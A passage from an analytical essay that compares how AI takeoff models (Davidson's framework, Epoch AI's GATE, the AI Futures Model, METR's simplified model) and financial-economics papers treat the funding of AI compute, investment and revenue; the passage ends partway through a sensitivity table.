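The 22% has looked too low for AI chips, however. Davidson put that market at about $20 billion, which would grow to about $60 billion after five years at 22%. Epoch AI more recently put industry spending on chips and data centers at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The comparison is loose, because a data center contains more than chips and the 22% applies to the production of all chips, including those for phones and laptops. Factories can make AI chips in place of others, and the model doesn't distinguish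 between them. Even so, Davidson seems to have underestimated how quickly money would move into AI. Davidson also suggests in the report that the rule may be too cautious about hardware research, because the rule raises the growth rate of spending without allowing for a one-time jump.

The model's most important limitation for financing is that nobody in it decides whether an investment is worth making. Davidson lists this limitation in the summary and calls the assumptions about wake-up "hacky". When a reader asked how automation would affect the incentive to invest, Davidson agreed that this was a significant weakness and described how it could slow takeoff. AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many people had recognized what AI could do, whereas a run at the model's ceiling would cost about $1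 trillion. Davidson added that Epoch AI was working on a model in which companies invest to maximize future profits.

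## Epoch's GATE model and investment chosen for its future value

In *GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, the amount invested depends on the returns it will bring. The model has a single imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, instead of companies. The planner controls the whole world's output and invests on behalf of the average household.

The planner's spending on chips and research increases effective compute. AI can then do more kinds of work, and more of each kind, so world output rises and the planner has more to invest. Davidson's model has a similar loop, but GATE has no "wake-up". In the default version, the planner knows from the first year how much AI will eventually be able to do, and invests accordingly.

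### The planner's problem

Each year the planner divides world output, Y, among five uses:

consumption + ordinary capital + computing hardware + hardware research + software research = Y.

Ordinary capital means things like factories and housing. The planner also splits the world's compute between training new models and running them. All of these choices serve one aim, which is to make the following as large as possible when added up over all future years t:

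e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η).

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and n is population growth, 0.25% a year by default. The discount rate β, 5% by default, makes the planner care less about later years. The parameter η controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled as it was before.

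The planner's required return is β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. That is 5% a year with no growth, 9.4% with 3% growth, and 34% with 20% growth. It rises with growth because there is less reason to save for people who are going to be rich anyway. The huge investments described below happen because the returns in the model are higher still.

### What it costs to build quickly

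Physical compute, Q, is the amount of computation that the world's AI hardware can do in a year. It changes according to

change in Q per year = i × H − 0.3 × Q,

where i is the value of new hardware at ordinary prices and H is computation per dollar. The last term removes 30% of the old stock each year, as chips fail or become obsolete. Multiplying Q by the efficiency of algorithms gives effective compute. Better algorithms therefore improve every chip already in place, while better chip designs only help with later purchases. A further term limits the total according to how much heat the Earth can shed, but this matters only when the stock is enormous.

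The planner has to pay more than i dollars for i dollars' worth of hardware, because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand overnight. The full cost is

Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1],

where x is new compute as a share of the existing stock. The timescale a is two years by default, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the exponent χ is 4. If the planner adds half as much compute as the world already has, hardware costs 3.75 times its ordinary price on average. Adding as much as the world already has raises the average to 10 times, and the last chip costs 27 times its ordinary price.

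Epoch AI chose the exponent by judgment, reasoning that the chip supply chain is unusually hard to expand, so costs should rise more steeply than for ordinary capital, where the exponent is 2. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a better explanation of them.

The table uses the formula to show how much these two numbers matter across the range of values the paper considers plausible. In each case, another chip is assumed to be worth 27 times its ordinary price to the planner, who keeps buying until the last one costs that much.

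| Exponent χ | Timescale a | New compute in the year, as a share of existing stock | Hardware spending (default = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 years | 210% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 year | 200% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2 years (default) | 100% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 years | 50% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 years | 64% | 0.6 |

Spending in the year varies almost fivefold. The planner spends less when chips are harder to produce, because fewer purchases raise the price of the last chip to 27 times the ordinary level. The calculation only roughly approximates a full run of the model, because it holds the value of a chip fixed. A planner facing steeper costs would spread purchases over more years, which would change a chip's value in each of those years.

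### A payer without lenders

GATE is the extreme form of capital-financed spending. Unlike the invented lab in the first section, its planner can spend the whole world's income, including that of people who have never used AI. AI revenue isn't a separate quantity in the model, so it can't limit spending. Automation raises output, which gives the planner more to invest later, but the planner doesn't have to wait for that output before investing.

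In the simulations, most of the spending comes early. The announcement of *GATE* describes compute investment that may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level when it was published, before AI has produced much of value. Part of the money comes from cutting investment in ordinary capital. A real lab that tried this would need lenders or shareholders willing to wait many years. It might have to repay loans before the automation arrived, and could go bankrupt if the automation was late. The model's planner can't default because it has nobody to repay, and the world gives up only consumption and ordinary capital.

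According to Golub's review, leaving aside the benefits of research that spill over to others, real markets would reach the planner's solution if they were "sufficiently complete", which roughly means that people could trade claims on any future income in any possible circumstances. A lab could then sell shares today in the profits from automation twenty years away, with separate contracts for the case where it never comes. GATE can therefore represent a world with perfect financing as well as one with a planner. However, it doesn't produce prices, wages or interest rates, so users can't see how expensive borrowing would become if the whole world tried to invest on this scale.

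### The $25 trillion result

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest about $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output. This is 50 times the full $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project. The five largest cloud companies spent roughly $380 billion on all capital expenditure that year, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Three months before Potlogea and Ho's article, Epoch AI had given a slightly lower figure of 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion, and called it unrealistic.

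GATE doesn't require the first year's investment to be close to the previous year's. Epoch AI explains in its documentation that the solver searches for the best path from the starting date onwards, so the early numbers can be very different from real ones. The result is best read as an estimate of how much spending would be worthwhile if the model's assumptions were true.

Potlogea and Ho trace most of it to the value of human work. The world's workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their jobs might take over much of that. Suppose full automation is ten years away, and that extra spending now would bring it one year closer. The gain is one additional year of automation, worth $50 trillion, ten years from now. Discounting it at 5% a year gives

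$50 trillion ÷ 1.05^10 = $31 trillion.

On these assumptions, spending $25 trillion today would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by about ten months.

The planner gains from extra output, which comes from having more workers, human or digital. Labor pay is only a proxy for this gain, because if AI takes over a job and the AI's owner collects the worker's wage, the world as a whole is no richer. With GATE's default settings, doubling the effective workforce while holding other capital fixed raises output by 57%. From a base of $110 trillion, that adds about $63 trillion a year, so $50 trillion is a reasonable estimate of the gain.

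A private investor would make the same calculation with a higher discount rate and a smaller share of the gains. The table shows what one year's acceleration is worth today if investors receive all $50 trillion or, for illustration, a tenth of it.

| Discount rate | Worth today, all gains captured | Worth today, 10% captured |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (planner, no growth in consumption) | $31 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
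| 9.4% (planner, 3% growth) | $20 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 20% (the investors in the invented lab) | $8.1 trillion | $0.8 trillion |

The bottom-right figure is only about twice what the cloud companies spent in 2025. That closeness doesn't explain the companies' behavior, because other combinations of numbers would give the same figure and nobody knows whether full automation is ten years away. But even rational investors who were sure full automation was coming would spend far less than the planner if they wanted an ordinary venture return and expected most of the benefits to go to others.

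### Why nobody invests that much

Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main reason for the gap. They suggest that AI companies may capture only a small part of the value they create, and that investors may be unsure how much work AI can ever automate. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits. Some tasks need robots, which could be expensive. Investors might also have psychological reasons, such as assuming that the world will go on much as before, following the crowd or avoiding bets whose odds they can't estimate. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho nevertheless take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, before counting any harm AI might do.

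Most of these aren't financing constraints. A lab faces a financing constraint when it can't raise money for a project that would repay its investors. Expected taxes, costly robots and doubts about automation make the project itself less attractive, so even a lab with unlimited cash would hesitate.

A lab's limited share of the gains is a borderline case of a financing constraint. A lab that keeps a tenth of the value it creates can't promise investors more than that tenth, so it may fail to fund a project whose benefits to the world are many times its cost. Davidson had the same worry about large training runs. Investor psychology comes closer to a true constraint, because it could leave a lab with a sound plan unable to find anyone willing to fund it.

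The list leaves out the most familiar financing constraints. Lenders want collateral, and a half-trained model is poor collateral. Loans may also fall due in five years even though the payoff is ten years away. GATE can't show how much these constraints would slow the build-up, because its planner never borrows.

### Runs with more cautious investors

Epoch AI built two of the explanations into the model as optional settings. The first, which deals with capture, reduces the apparent effect of research spending by a fixed factor to represent discoveries that benefit a company's competitors. When Potlogea and Ho set this factor to 10, investment in 2025 barely changed.

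This is weaker evidence about capture than it seems, because the factor applies only to hardware and software research, and chips still bring in their full value. In practice, competition can also force a lab to pass the savings from its chips on to customers, so the lab loses much of their benefit. Testing this would require reducing the returns to all AI investment. Golub recommended adding investment taxes and subsidies to the model, which would allow something similar, and thought they could change the timing of automation considerably.

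The second setting deals with uncertainty. The planner considers several possible limits on how much work AI can automate and gives each a probability. All the possibilities look the same until automation passes one of the limits, at which point the planner rules it out. In an example from the documentation, investors begin with a 50% chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance of full automation. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the paper's formula raises the last two chances to 60% and 40%. (The documentation gives 55% and 45%, because it divides the rejected half equally between them.)

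Potlogea and Ho gave even odds to full automation and to AI never doing more than 30% of the world's work, and kept the research setting at 10. The planner's initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, or from roughly $26 trillion to $17 trillion. This is the largest reduction they report, but the remaining sum is still more than 40 times what the cloud companies spent.

Uncertainty also affects when the planner invests. In this run, the planner can't be sure that full automation is possible until automation passes 30%, so it has a reason to hold back some spending until then. This is a little like Davidson's wake-up, except that the planner responds to evidence about how far automation can go.

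However, investors in GATE can be too cautious but never too hopeful, because the true limit in the simulation is always the highest one they considered, whatever beliefs the user enters. GATE therefore has no runs in which the world spends trillions of dollars on chips and AI then gets stuck at 30%. Lenders would worry about that outcome most, and expecting it would make capital harder to raise in reality than it is for the model's planner.

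### The growth forecast and the reviews

GATE's default settings produce world economic growth of 23% in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the probability of growth above 20% that year at around one in a thousand, and reading the GATE paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell supposed that AI capable of all non-physical work arrived immediately and that such work made up a quarter of the total. To reach GATE's figure, companies would still have to automate all of it by 2027, with no time to reinvest the proceeds or build robots. Potlogea and Ho agree that the forecast is extremely unlikely to come true. The speakers on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* projected growth of about 10% a year by 2035.

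The growth forecast also depends on the investment result. The model reaches 23% growth in 2027 after the planner invests on a huge scale in 2025 and 2026. Nobody invested that much, so ordinary growth in 2027 would be weak evidence about whether the rest of the model is right.

According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the model has more than forty parameters that users can change on a website. When Benzell entered the largest compute requirement for full automation that the site accepts, about 30,000 times the default, growth still reached 10% in 2030. Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which AI goes from automating few tasks to automating all of them, which delayed the surge in growth by a year, to 2028. Both objected that even the most pessimistic settings produce a boom.

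Benzell's main complaint was about saving, which stands in for finance in GATE. The planner's preferences determine how much the world saves, and Benzell had advised Epoch AI to let users enter a saving rate instead. Governments can change national saving by running deficits. Automation would also shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. If people expect to be rich, they may save less just when AI companies need the money. GATE allows for some of this last effect through η, but Benzell suspected that it underestimates it. This is a strong objection to using GATE to forecast funding, because the model's preferences describe an average household, while AI investment depends on the people who have money to invest.

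Benzell and Fradkin also discussed whether competition would lead to more or less investment than the planner chooses. Fradkin guessed that companies would underinvest because others would share the benefits. Benzell pointed out that competing labs duplicate each other's work, and suggested dividing the model's training compute by five to account for five leading labs. Under that assumption, investors would have to spend five times as much as the planner for the same progress. Golub added that firms may overinvest when they expect the winner to take most of the market.

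Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it was too conservative. He considered it better than earlier models at showing how revenue from automation pays for chip factories. But he argued that its assumptions in effect ignore AI that is faster or more capable than people, and that such AI could speed up research or find new ways to make chips. The fastest preset scenario on the website was much slower than the takeoff he expected. He also noted that GATE has no separate category for the compute that labs use for experiments, which he thought was larger than the compute used for training or useful inference.

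This criticism matters most towards the end of a takeoff. In its documentation, Epoch AI warns that GATE probably makes poor predictions close to full automation and afterwards. Training in the model mainly serves to automate more tasks, so once AI can do everything that people can do, the planner has no reason to train anything better, and training compute falls to zero. Real labs would presumably go on to build AI that does what no person can. The solver also works in steps of one year, so it can't show how spending changes during a takeoff that lasts only a few months.

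## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model, where revenue measures capability

In GATE, expected returns determine how much the world spends on compute. The AI Futures Project instead estimates the leading lab's future compute and treats revenue mainly as a sign of how capable the lab's AI has become. It first published compute and revenue figures in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the fictional lab OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence within about a year.

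### Compute and revenue in AI 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) starts from the supply of chips. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year, and factories would produce 1.65 times as many, limited by packaging and memory. The leading lab's share of the stock would also grow, to between 15% and 20%, so its computing power would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Its spending would grow by a factor of only about 2.5 a year, because computation would get cheaper.

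Dean projected revenue separately. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $1 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024, and Dean extended that trend, slowing it gradually. Dean expected growth to stay exponential because customers would pay high prices for AI agents that could replace remote workers.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4 | 14 | 45 | 140 |
| Compute cost, from the financial projection | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
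| Compute cost, from the breakdown by use | 5.4 | 12.5 | 30 | 120 |
| Part of the breakdown spent on serving customers | 1.8 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 20 |
| Implied inference gross margin | 55% | 73% | 81% | 86% |

Dean's two sets of compute costs differ somewhat, but in both, revenue exceeds the compute bill from 2026 on. In the financial projection, the lab has $5 billion left over in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 to cover salaries and everything else.

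The last two rows follow from Dean's estimate that the share of compute serving customers would fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% by the end of 2027. Each dollar of inference compute would then have to bring in about three times as much revenue as in 2024, which could happen if companies pay far more for an agent that does a whole job than for a chatbot. Without that increase, earning $140 billion would take $62 billion of inference compute instead of $20 billion. The lab's total compute bill would be $162 billion, turning its surplus into a deficit.

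The revenue forecast itself has held up well so far. Anthropic took in more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to documents reported by Fortune (2026), so it could reach $45 billion for the year.

### Whether the revenue was meant to pay for the compute

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) examines whether a lab could afford the AI 2027 scenario. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on parts of it, looked for a way OpenAI could reach a revenue run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027.

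FutureSearch found that the time the fastest-growing companies take to reach $100 billion in revenue had been falling by about 40% a decade, and projected that OpenAI would stay on that trend. It projected that consumer subscriptions would grow from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion, business software from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion, and agents from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion, about two-thirds of the total. FutureSearch concluded that this revenue would be enough to fund the scenario's compute, provided that agents became reliable enough to sell.

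So the revenue was supposed to be large enough to pay for the compute, but it didn't determine how much compute the lab got. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalled that Dean did much of the compute forecast early and that the team basically carried it over into the story. If agents had sold badly in the scenario, revenue would have fallen without reducing the compute forecast.

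The figures are also only loosely consistent. Dean expected the leading lab to reach a run rate of $50 billion at the end of 2026. A company that triples its revenue over a year and finishes at that rate takes in about $30 billion during the year, rather than $45 billion. The gap would be a serious problem in a budget, but it matters much less in a plausibility check.

Writing as romeo in a forum discussion, Dean explained that the revenue figures followed from the scenario's assumption of rapid AI progress and were not a median forecast for OpenAI or any other company. Dean added that $140 billion might even be conservative for a company with agents as capable as the scenario's.

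Revenue informally affects one part of the forecast, how compute is divided among companies. Dean projects that Meta's share of the world's AI chips will fall from 12% to 9% because its AI revenue doesn't justify building as aggressively as its rivals, and estimates that Anthropic had slightly less compute than OpenAI in 2024 because lower revenue gave it less access to capital. These are judgments about how investors behave. They don't change the worldwide total, which the forecast derives from chip production.

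### Compute as an input to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) simulates how AI speeds up AI research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a lab's entire coding staff. As in Davidson's framework, progress depends on effective compute. The model calculates software efficiency, one part of effective compute, from the work of human researchers and AIs and from the experiments they run. The forecasters enter the other part, the amount of compute, as a fixed time series, and do the same for the number of human staff.

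The AI Futures Project expects growth in compute and staff to slow as labs run into limits on chip production, investment, hiring and energy. Investment therefore affects the AI Futures Model's compute projection, but the model has no separate variable for it. Compute and staff grow more slowly in this model than in the forecast behind AI 2027, which accounts for about one year of a five-year delay in the forecast for a superhuman coder. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project confirmed that this growth slows further the longer the projection runs.

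*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, approximates the slowdown in compute growth that the AI Futures Model projects after 2030. In METR's approximation, the leading lab's compute grows by a factor of 2 a year in 2030, and that factor falls steadily to 1.25 in 2058. At those rates, compute grows about 550-fold over the 2030s. If it kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, METR's rate for the years before 2029, it would grow about 14,000-fold.

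If computation per dollar improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, as Dean assumed for the late 2020s, these rates imply that the lab's compute spending grows by 86% a year before 2029 and by 43% in 2030. The AI Futures Model includes no check on whether anyone would fund this spending, or whether a lab with fast-growing sales would spend more.

In the AI Futures Model, revenue does not affect compute. METR notes that, unlike GATE, neither its own model nor the AI Futures Model includes the effects of AI on the wider economy that feed back into AI progress. When the outlook for funding changes, someone has to edit the compute series by hand. In mid-2026, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that nobody had updated the series since December, although the forecaster had by then become more optimistic about data center spending.

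### METR's eight-parameter version

METR's model keeps the same treatment of compute but cuts the number of parameters from 33 to eight, which makes it easier to see how much the compute path matters. Its main equation is

change in S per year = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When AI can do half the tasks, people work on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labor and compute help, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

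More compute therefore speeds up research and also raises effective compute directly. With α and ζ in the middle of METR's ranges, doubling compute makes software improve about 60% faster straight away, while doubling the number of researchers makes it improve only about 16% faster. A lab that could raise enough money to double its compute would gain a lot.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. METR tested how the date changes with each uncertain parameter and found that β and the speed of automation matter most. The test didn't measure the effect of funding, because METR specified a single path for compute. METR thinks only "hitting a wall" or a deliberate slowdown would keep a reasonable model from predicting superhuman AI researchers before 2036. Its description of "hitting a wall" includes slower growth in compute and staff around 2030.

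*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also feeds a compute path into a model of AI progress, but takes the path from OpenAI's spending forecasts. The path therefore reflects the plans of a specific company paying for compute, though those plans could change if its sales fall short of expectations.

### Using revenue to estimate capability

The AI Futures Project had considered revenue as evidence from the start. Its December 2025 post extrapolated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this extrapolation some weight, but they wanted to model what drives revenue, and they didn't know what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

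The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made revenue an input to the model. The original version estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. The update added two other ways to make this estimate, one based on how much AI speeds up a lab's programmers and one based on the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer.

For the revenue method, the forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

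revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15).

The forecasters then guess how much the leading developer will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, and find the score at which revenue would reach that level. The leading score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year, so the historical relationship implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. The forecasters expected a slowdown soon, and their median estimates of the current growth rate were between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At those rates, the score would rise by 18 to 21 points in the time revenue takes to grow tenfold, if it keeps rising by 15 points a year.

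Suppose the leading developer earns $50 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows how many years it would take to reach three illustrative thresholds for an Automated Coder.

| Annualized revenue at the threshold | Growing 10-fold a year | 7-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| $1 trillion | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
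| $3 trillion | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

A tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the date by only 12 to 17 months, because revenue is growing so fast. The method is much more vulnerable to a slowdown in growth. If revenue only doubled each year, the same error would move the date by more than three years.

Linking revenue to the index instead of the calendar lets the model account for changes in the pace of AI progress. If a shortage of data centers halved the index's growth to 7.5 points a year, the historical relationship implies that revenue would grow only 3.2-fold annually and take 2.6 years instead of 1.3 to reach $1 trillion. In the model, less compute leads to less capable AI and therefore less revenue, but the lower revenue has no further effect.

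The update acknowledges that revenue also depends on inference margins and on the share of compute that a lab uses to serve customers. Rearranging the budget identity gives

revenue = compute budget × share used for inference ÷ (1 − inference gross margin).

A lab with a $40 billion compute budget, 30% of it for inference, and a 50% margin earns $24 billion. If it raises the inference share to 45% and the margin to 70%, it earns $60 billion from the same budget. Based on the historical relationship between revenue and capability, that rise looks like a gain of six index points, or nearly five months of progress, even if the lab's models are no better. Part of the higher margin might reflect better models that customers will pay more for, but the shift towards inference leaves less compute for research, which would slow progress later.

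One of the forecasters had noted this problem earlier in the year, in a reply under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Extending past trends would put Anthropic's run rate at $100 billion by the end of 2026 and OpenAI's at only $60 billion. This seemed hard to believe because Anthropic had less compute. To reach $100 billion, it would have to take compute away from research and training or earn much higher margins.

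The update lowers the assumed growth rate to account for these complications. It also warns that revenue might not be an exponential function of the index even if margins and compute shares stayed constant. The forecasters give most weight to the estimate based on programmers' speed, partly because they have a clearer idea of how much an Automated Coder would speed up coding than of how much its developer would earn. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for each and acknowledged that they might have favored their existing views.

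### What the missing link changes

When compute is fixed in advance, revenue can grow much faster than compute spending. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and gets cheaper at Dean's rate, a lab's compute bill rises about 3.4-fold in two years. Revenue growing five- to sevenfold a year would rise 25- to 49-fold over the same period. A lab whose compute spending now equals its revenue would then spend 7% to 14% of its revenue on compute. A real lab in that position would surely try to buy more chips, or bid up the price of the ones available.

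In the AI Futures Model, weak revenue can lead a forecaster to expect an Automated Coder later, but it doesn't slow the growth of the lab's compute. The model in effect assumes that investors always agree to fund the next step. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold scale-up at once, and would rather pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, look at the returns, and then decide whether to continue.

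This probably makes the range of forecasts too narrow. Fast progress should bring in money for more compute, which would speed up progress further, while slow progress should make funding scarcer. If compute follows the same path in both cases, the simulations understate the difference between them. The model also shortens its forecast after a surprisingly good year for revenue because the revenue suggests that AI is more capable, but it doesn't account for the additional compute that labs will probably be able to afford.

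There are still good reasons to leave the link out. Over two or three years, the supply of chips may limit a lab more than money does. Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to expand quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's existing compute. To include the link, the forecasters would need to add assumptions about margins, investors and chip prices to a model that already has 33 parameters, several of them guesses. Since software produces most of the progress in most of their simulations, a better projection of compute might not change the central forecast much.

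These reasons are weaker for the slow simulations. In December 2025, Lifland put a 10% chance on full automation of coding arriving after 2085. In such a future, decades of compute growth would matter, and labs would have to keep finding ways to pay for it. The forecasters partly allow for economic feedback by adjusting the results by hand. Lifland shortens the model's takeoffs because the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Another forecaster randomly caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped. Both adjustments speed up takeoff, so neither accounts for investors losing patience.

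## Two models from financial economics and what high valuations pay for

The AI Futures Model does not include investors who could lose patience. Two papers from 2026 focus on investors' beliefs. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, a draft from MIT, shows how optimism about AI could lead investors to fund a large build-up of capital, and how a loss of confidence could reverse it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate how much growth would justify the spending of five technology companies.

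### Market value and replacement cost

In Caballero's model, investment depends on Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by what it would cost to replace. If a data center that costs $10 billion to build adds $12 billion to its owner's market value, q is 1.2 and building another is worthwhile. If it adds only $8 billion, the owner does better to let old equipment wear out. The growth rate of capital is

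ψ × ln q − δ,

where δ is the depreciation rate and ψ is how strongly investment responds to prices. For illustration, Caballero sets δ to 5% a year and ψ to 3. Capital then grows by 24% a year when q is 1.1, but shrinks by 5% when q is 1 and by 20% when q is 0.95.

A high share price helps a company fund its spending only when the company sells new shares or borrows against its value. Caballero cites an estimate, attributed to Goldman Sachs, that AI-related companies gained roughly $19 trillion in market value after ChatGPT came out, but most of that is a higher price for shares that people already owned. To raise $20 billion, a lab worth $200 billion has to sell new shares equal to 10% of its value, while a lab worth $1 trillion has to sell only 2%. Somebody still has to provide the $20 billion, and in the model, the owners of capital do so by consuming less during the boom.

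### Two stable outcomes

Capital in this economy can settle at a low level or a high one, for two reasons. The first is that AI capital does workers' jobs. Normally each extra machine earns less than the last because there are fewer workers per machine. While companies are deploying AI, new capital also does the work of labor, so the earnings from each extra unit stop falling. They start falling again once companies have deployed all the AI they can.

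The second reason is that richer owners save a larger share of their income, so they accept a lower return. In the long run,

required return = ρ ÷ (1 + θW),

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is the return they would want if they had almost none, and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. With the example numbers in Caballero's July 2026 revision, the required return is 3.0% at the low level of capital and 2.6% at the high level, which is a third larger. Between them lies a threshold. Without a burst of optimism, capital below it shrinks back to the low level, and capital above it keeps growing.

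In the May draft, a boom begins when investors become optimistic together. Share prices jump, q rises and companies build. Interest rates stay fairly high early on, while the building absorbs resources. As AI takes over more work, income moves from workers to owners, who save much of it, and rates eventually fall. Investors who foresee this will pay more for shares from the start, because lower rates make future earnings worth more. At the end, q returns to its normal level, but the economy keeps the larger stock of capital.

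Pessimism can stop this partway. If investors start to doubt that others will keep paying, prices fall and companies stop building. The extra wealth and saving then don't build up, so interest rates don't fall as far as investors had hoped, and the lower prices turn out to be justified. Equipment wears out faster than companies replace it until capital is back at the low level.

### The July revision

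The revised paper drops the claim that this boom could be fully rational. Caballero now finds that if investors priced capital correctly, the economy would never leave the low level of capital. The build-up happens only if investors overestimate the returns until capital passes the threshold. After that, prices can fall to a realistic level without undoing the build-up.

In the revised example, investors initially expect an extra return of five percentage points that never comes. The economy reaches the high level if the evidence takes 20 years to halve that expectation, but the boom fails if it takes only one. The AI share-price falls of late 2026 would therefore matter most if they stopped companies from building before the threshold.

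Calling the surviving capital a permanent legacy is more convincing for buildings than for chips. Four years after all investment stopped, about 80% of the capital would remain at Caballero's depreciation rate of 5%, but only about a quarter would remain at the 30% rate GATE uses for AI hardware. In the revised example, AI capital earns about 9 cents a year per dollar of replacement cost, which couldn't cover 30 cents of depreciation. The example isn't calibrated, and chips would presumably earn more in a version with separate figures for them. Still, compute bought during a boom may not outlast the boom by long.

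The main idea a takeoff model could borrow is that capital can shrink. Davidson's "wake-up" can't reverse, and the AI Futures Model fixes its compute path in advance. A modeler could instead let spending depend on investors' expectations, and let those expectations fade unless AI progress confirms them. The natural threshold would be the point where AI products earn enough to replace and expand the labs' compute without new outside capital. A lab would have to shrink if it lost its investors before that point, but could keep growing on revenue if it lost them later.

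How much this matters depends on how productive AI is. Caballero shows in the May draft that sufficiently productive AI removes the low outcome, so capital builds up regardless of investors' mood. A world close to full automation might well be like that. Government deficits, higher borrowing costs for AI companies and faster obsolescence can instead remove the high outcome. Caballero calls the draft a "possibility argument" and does not estimate in either version which case the real economy is in.

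### What spending implies about expected growth

In GATE, a planner decides how much to invest based on what AI will be worth. Wachter and Wachter work backwards from actual investment to what AI would have to be worth to justify it. They assume that companies don't knowingly lose money and that the last dollar invested just breaks even.

Their model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Output in each is productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3). Companies add capital until the last dollar earns only the required return plus depreciation, which gives

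desired capital = productivity × [(1/3) ÷ (required return + depreciation)]^1.5.

The model represents AI progress as a rare "boom" that multiplies the AI sector's productivity all at once. If productivity doubles and nothing else changes, companies want twice as much capital, so investment surges after a boom.

The data are the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year in which the companies only replaced worn-out equipment. With 25% depreciation, spending of $155 billion implies that they owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they are expected to spend $2,452 billion. If g is the factor by which productivity rose,

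620 × [0.25 + (g − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × g] = 2,452,

so g is about 2.7. The three terms in brackets cover a year's depreciation on the old capital, the expansion to the new level, and three years' depreciation at that level.

| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies' spending | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 (forecast) | 1,090 (estimate) |
| Spending in the model | 155 | 155 | 1,202 | 417 | 417 | 417 |

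The model matches total spending but not its timing. Its companies do most of their building in 2024, whereas about three-quarters of the actual spending falls in 2026 and 2027. Wachter and Wachter point out that standard construction delays wouldn't fix this, because spending would still slow down after a single boom. A likelier partial explanation is that companies became more optimistic each year, so the data would reflect several changes of belief rather than one.

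The estimate also implies a profit target of about $670 billion a year before depreciation, up from about $250 billion before the boom. Capital of about $1.67 trillion has to earn 40 cents per dollar each year, 25 to cover depreciation and 15 for investors. Not all of the increase has to come from AI products, because the spending also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

### How firm the estimate is

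Wachter's *AI transition calculator*, a spreadsheet that accompanies the paper, lets readers change its main inputs. The table shows how the productivity estimate responds to several changes. The figure for slower depreciation is from the paper, and the others are calculated with its formulas.

| Assumption changed | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
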